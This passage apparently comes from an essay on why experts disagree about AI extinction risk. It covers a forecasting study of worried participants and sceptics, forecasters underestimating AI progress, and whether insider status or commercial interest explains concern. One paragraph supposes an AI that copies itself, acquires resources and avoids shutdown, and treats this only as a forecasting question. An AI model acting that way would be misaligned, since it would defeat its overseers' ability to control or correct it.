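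The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking on video calls. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the probability that within a thousand years it would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
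| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics and the worried group moved slightly closer together, but many participants did not think the debate had caused the change. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant, so lack of effort does not explain why the sceptics stayed sceptical. The sceptics thought severe harm fairly likely in the long run, and disagreed with the worried group mainly about this century.

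The institute then asked which events before 2030 would change the participants' minds. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was, and how high they would put the risk by 2100 if it happened and if it did not. One of the most useful questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

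The gap is hard to close. If a sceptic raised their estimate from 0.12% to 1% on hearing that such an AI existed, that eightfold increase would still leave them 19 points below someone at 20%. To close the gap, the two sides would have to agree about what happens after such an AI appears, and few events before 2030 would settle that.

The institute concluded that the disagreement came mainly from different expectations about the more distant future and different views of how the world works. The sceptics tended to expect change to be slow and people to adapt to it, and wanted strong evidence before believing in something as unusual as extinction. The worried participants were more willing to think that a new kind of mind could break the usual patterns. Part of the disagreement is about which past events make good comparisons, as in the dispute between Cegłowski and MIRI.

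The sample was small, and the institute had deliberately recruited people who disagreed, so the results can't show what sceptics in general are like. Open Philanthropy also funded the project. But the study is good evidence against the idea that all informed people would agree if they talked for long enough.

Forecasters have since turned out to underestimate how fast AI would progress. In a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Domain experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard. However, the institute found that people whose short-term forecasts had been right were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than those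 whose forecasts had been wrong.

### The new insiders

Outsider status no longer explains the fear of superintelligence. It seemed to in 2012, when many of the people who had this fear were outside universities and large companies, and so had little to lose by holding a strange opinion. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in July 2026 employees of AI companies expressed the concern in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Silva points out that most leading developers now publish safety frameworks that cover loss of control over AI, as well as cyber-attacks and weapons of mass destruction.

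Many prominent people still reject the concern, including LeCun and Newport. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades and which people can control by ordinary means. Because there are now prominent people on both sides, it is hard to predict a person's view from their status.

An insider's concern is also less independent evidence than it looks, because some of the new insiders had earlier taken part in the debate as outsiders. Dario Amodei joined Karnofsky's telephone call with Tallinn in 2011, long before he ran Anthropic. Ahmed and colleagues describe how students moved from reading groups into AI companies, so an employee may have been worried before joining one. Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind is better evidence, since he had spent decades on neural networks and did not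 come from the rationalist community. It would help to know how many of the employees who signed the letter were worried before they were hired.

The community has remained partly outside academia by choice. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, and so avoided some of the drawbacks of universities but may have lost some of the advantages.

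Commercial interest is just as hard to use as an explanation. Critics such as Becker say that companies benefit from warnings because these make their products seem powerful. Baum expected companies to benefit from scepticism because it would help them avoid regulation. Both could be right, and a company may even do both. OpenAI's chief executive signed the statement on extinction, and its president later gave money to fight regulation. But if the desire for profit can explain alarm and scepticism equally well, it does not help us predict which one someone will express.

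Cases where people's opinions conflict with their interests are more informative. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would let former employees keep their shares. LeCun was sceptical while he worked for Meta and remained so after he left to start his own company. Their opinions evidently did not depend on their employers, though this does not prove that any of them is right.

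The boundary work has changed too. In 2009 the leaders of the AI researchers' association treated the worried side as outsiders to the field. In 2025 Newport complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed critics like him as "Johnny-come-lately kids", as if only the original believers were allowed to discuss the subject. A safety researcher replied under Newport's post that Newport had misunderstood, and that Yudkowsky meant people who had only recently heard of AI and who thought that if language models could not become superintelligent, nothing could.
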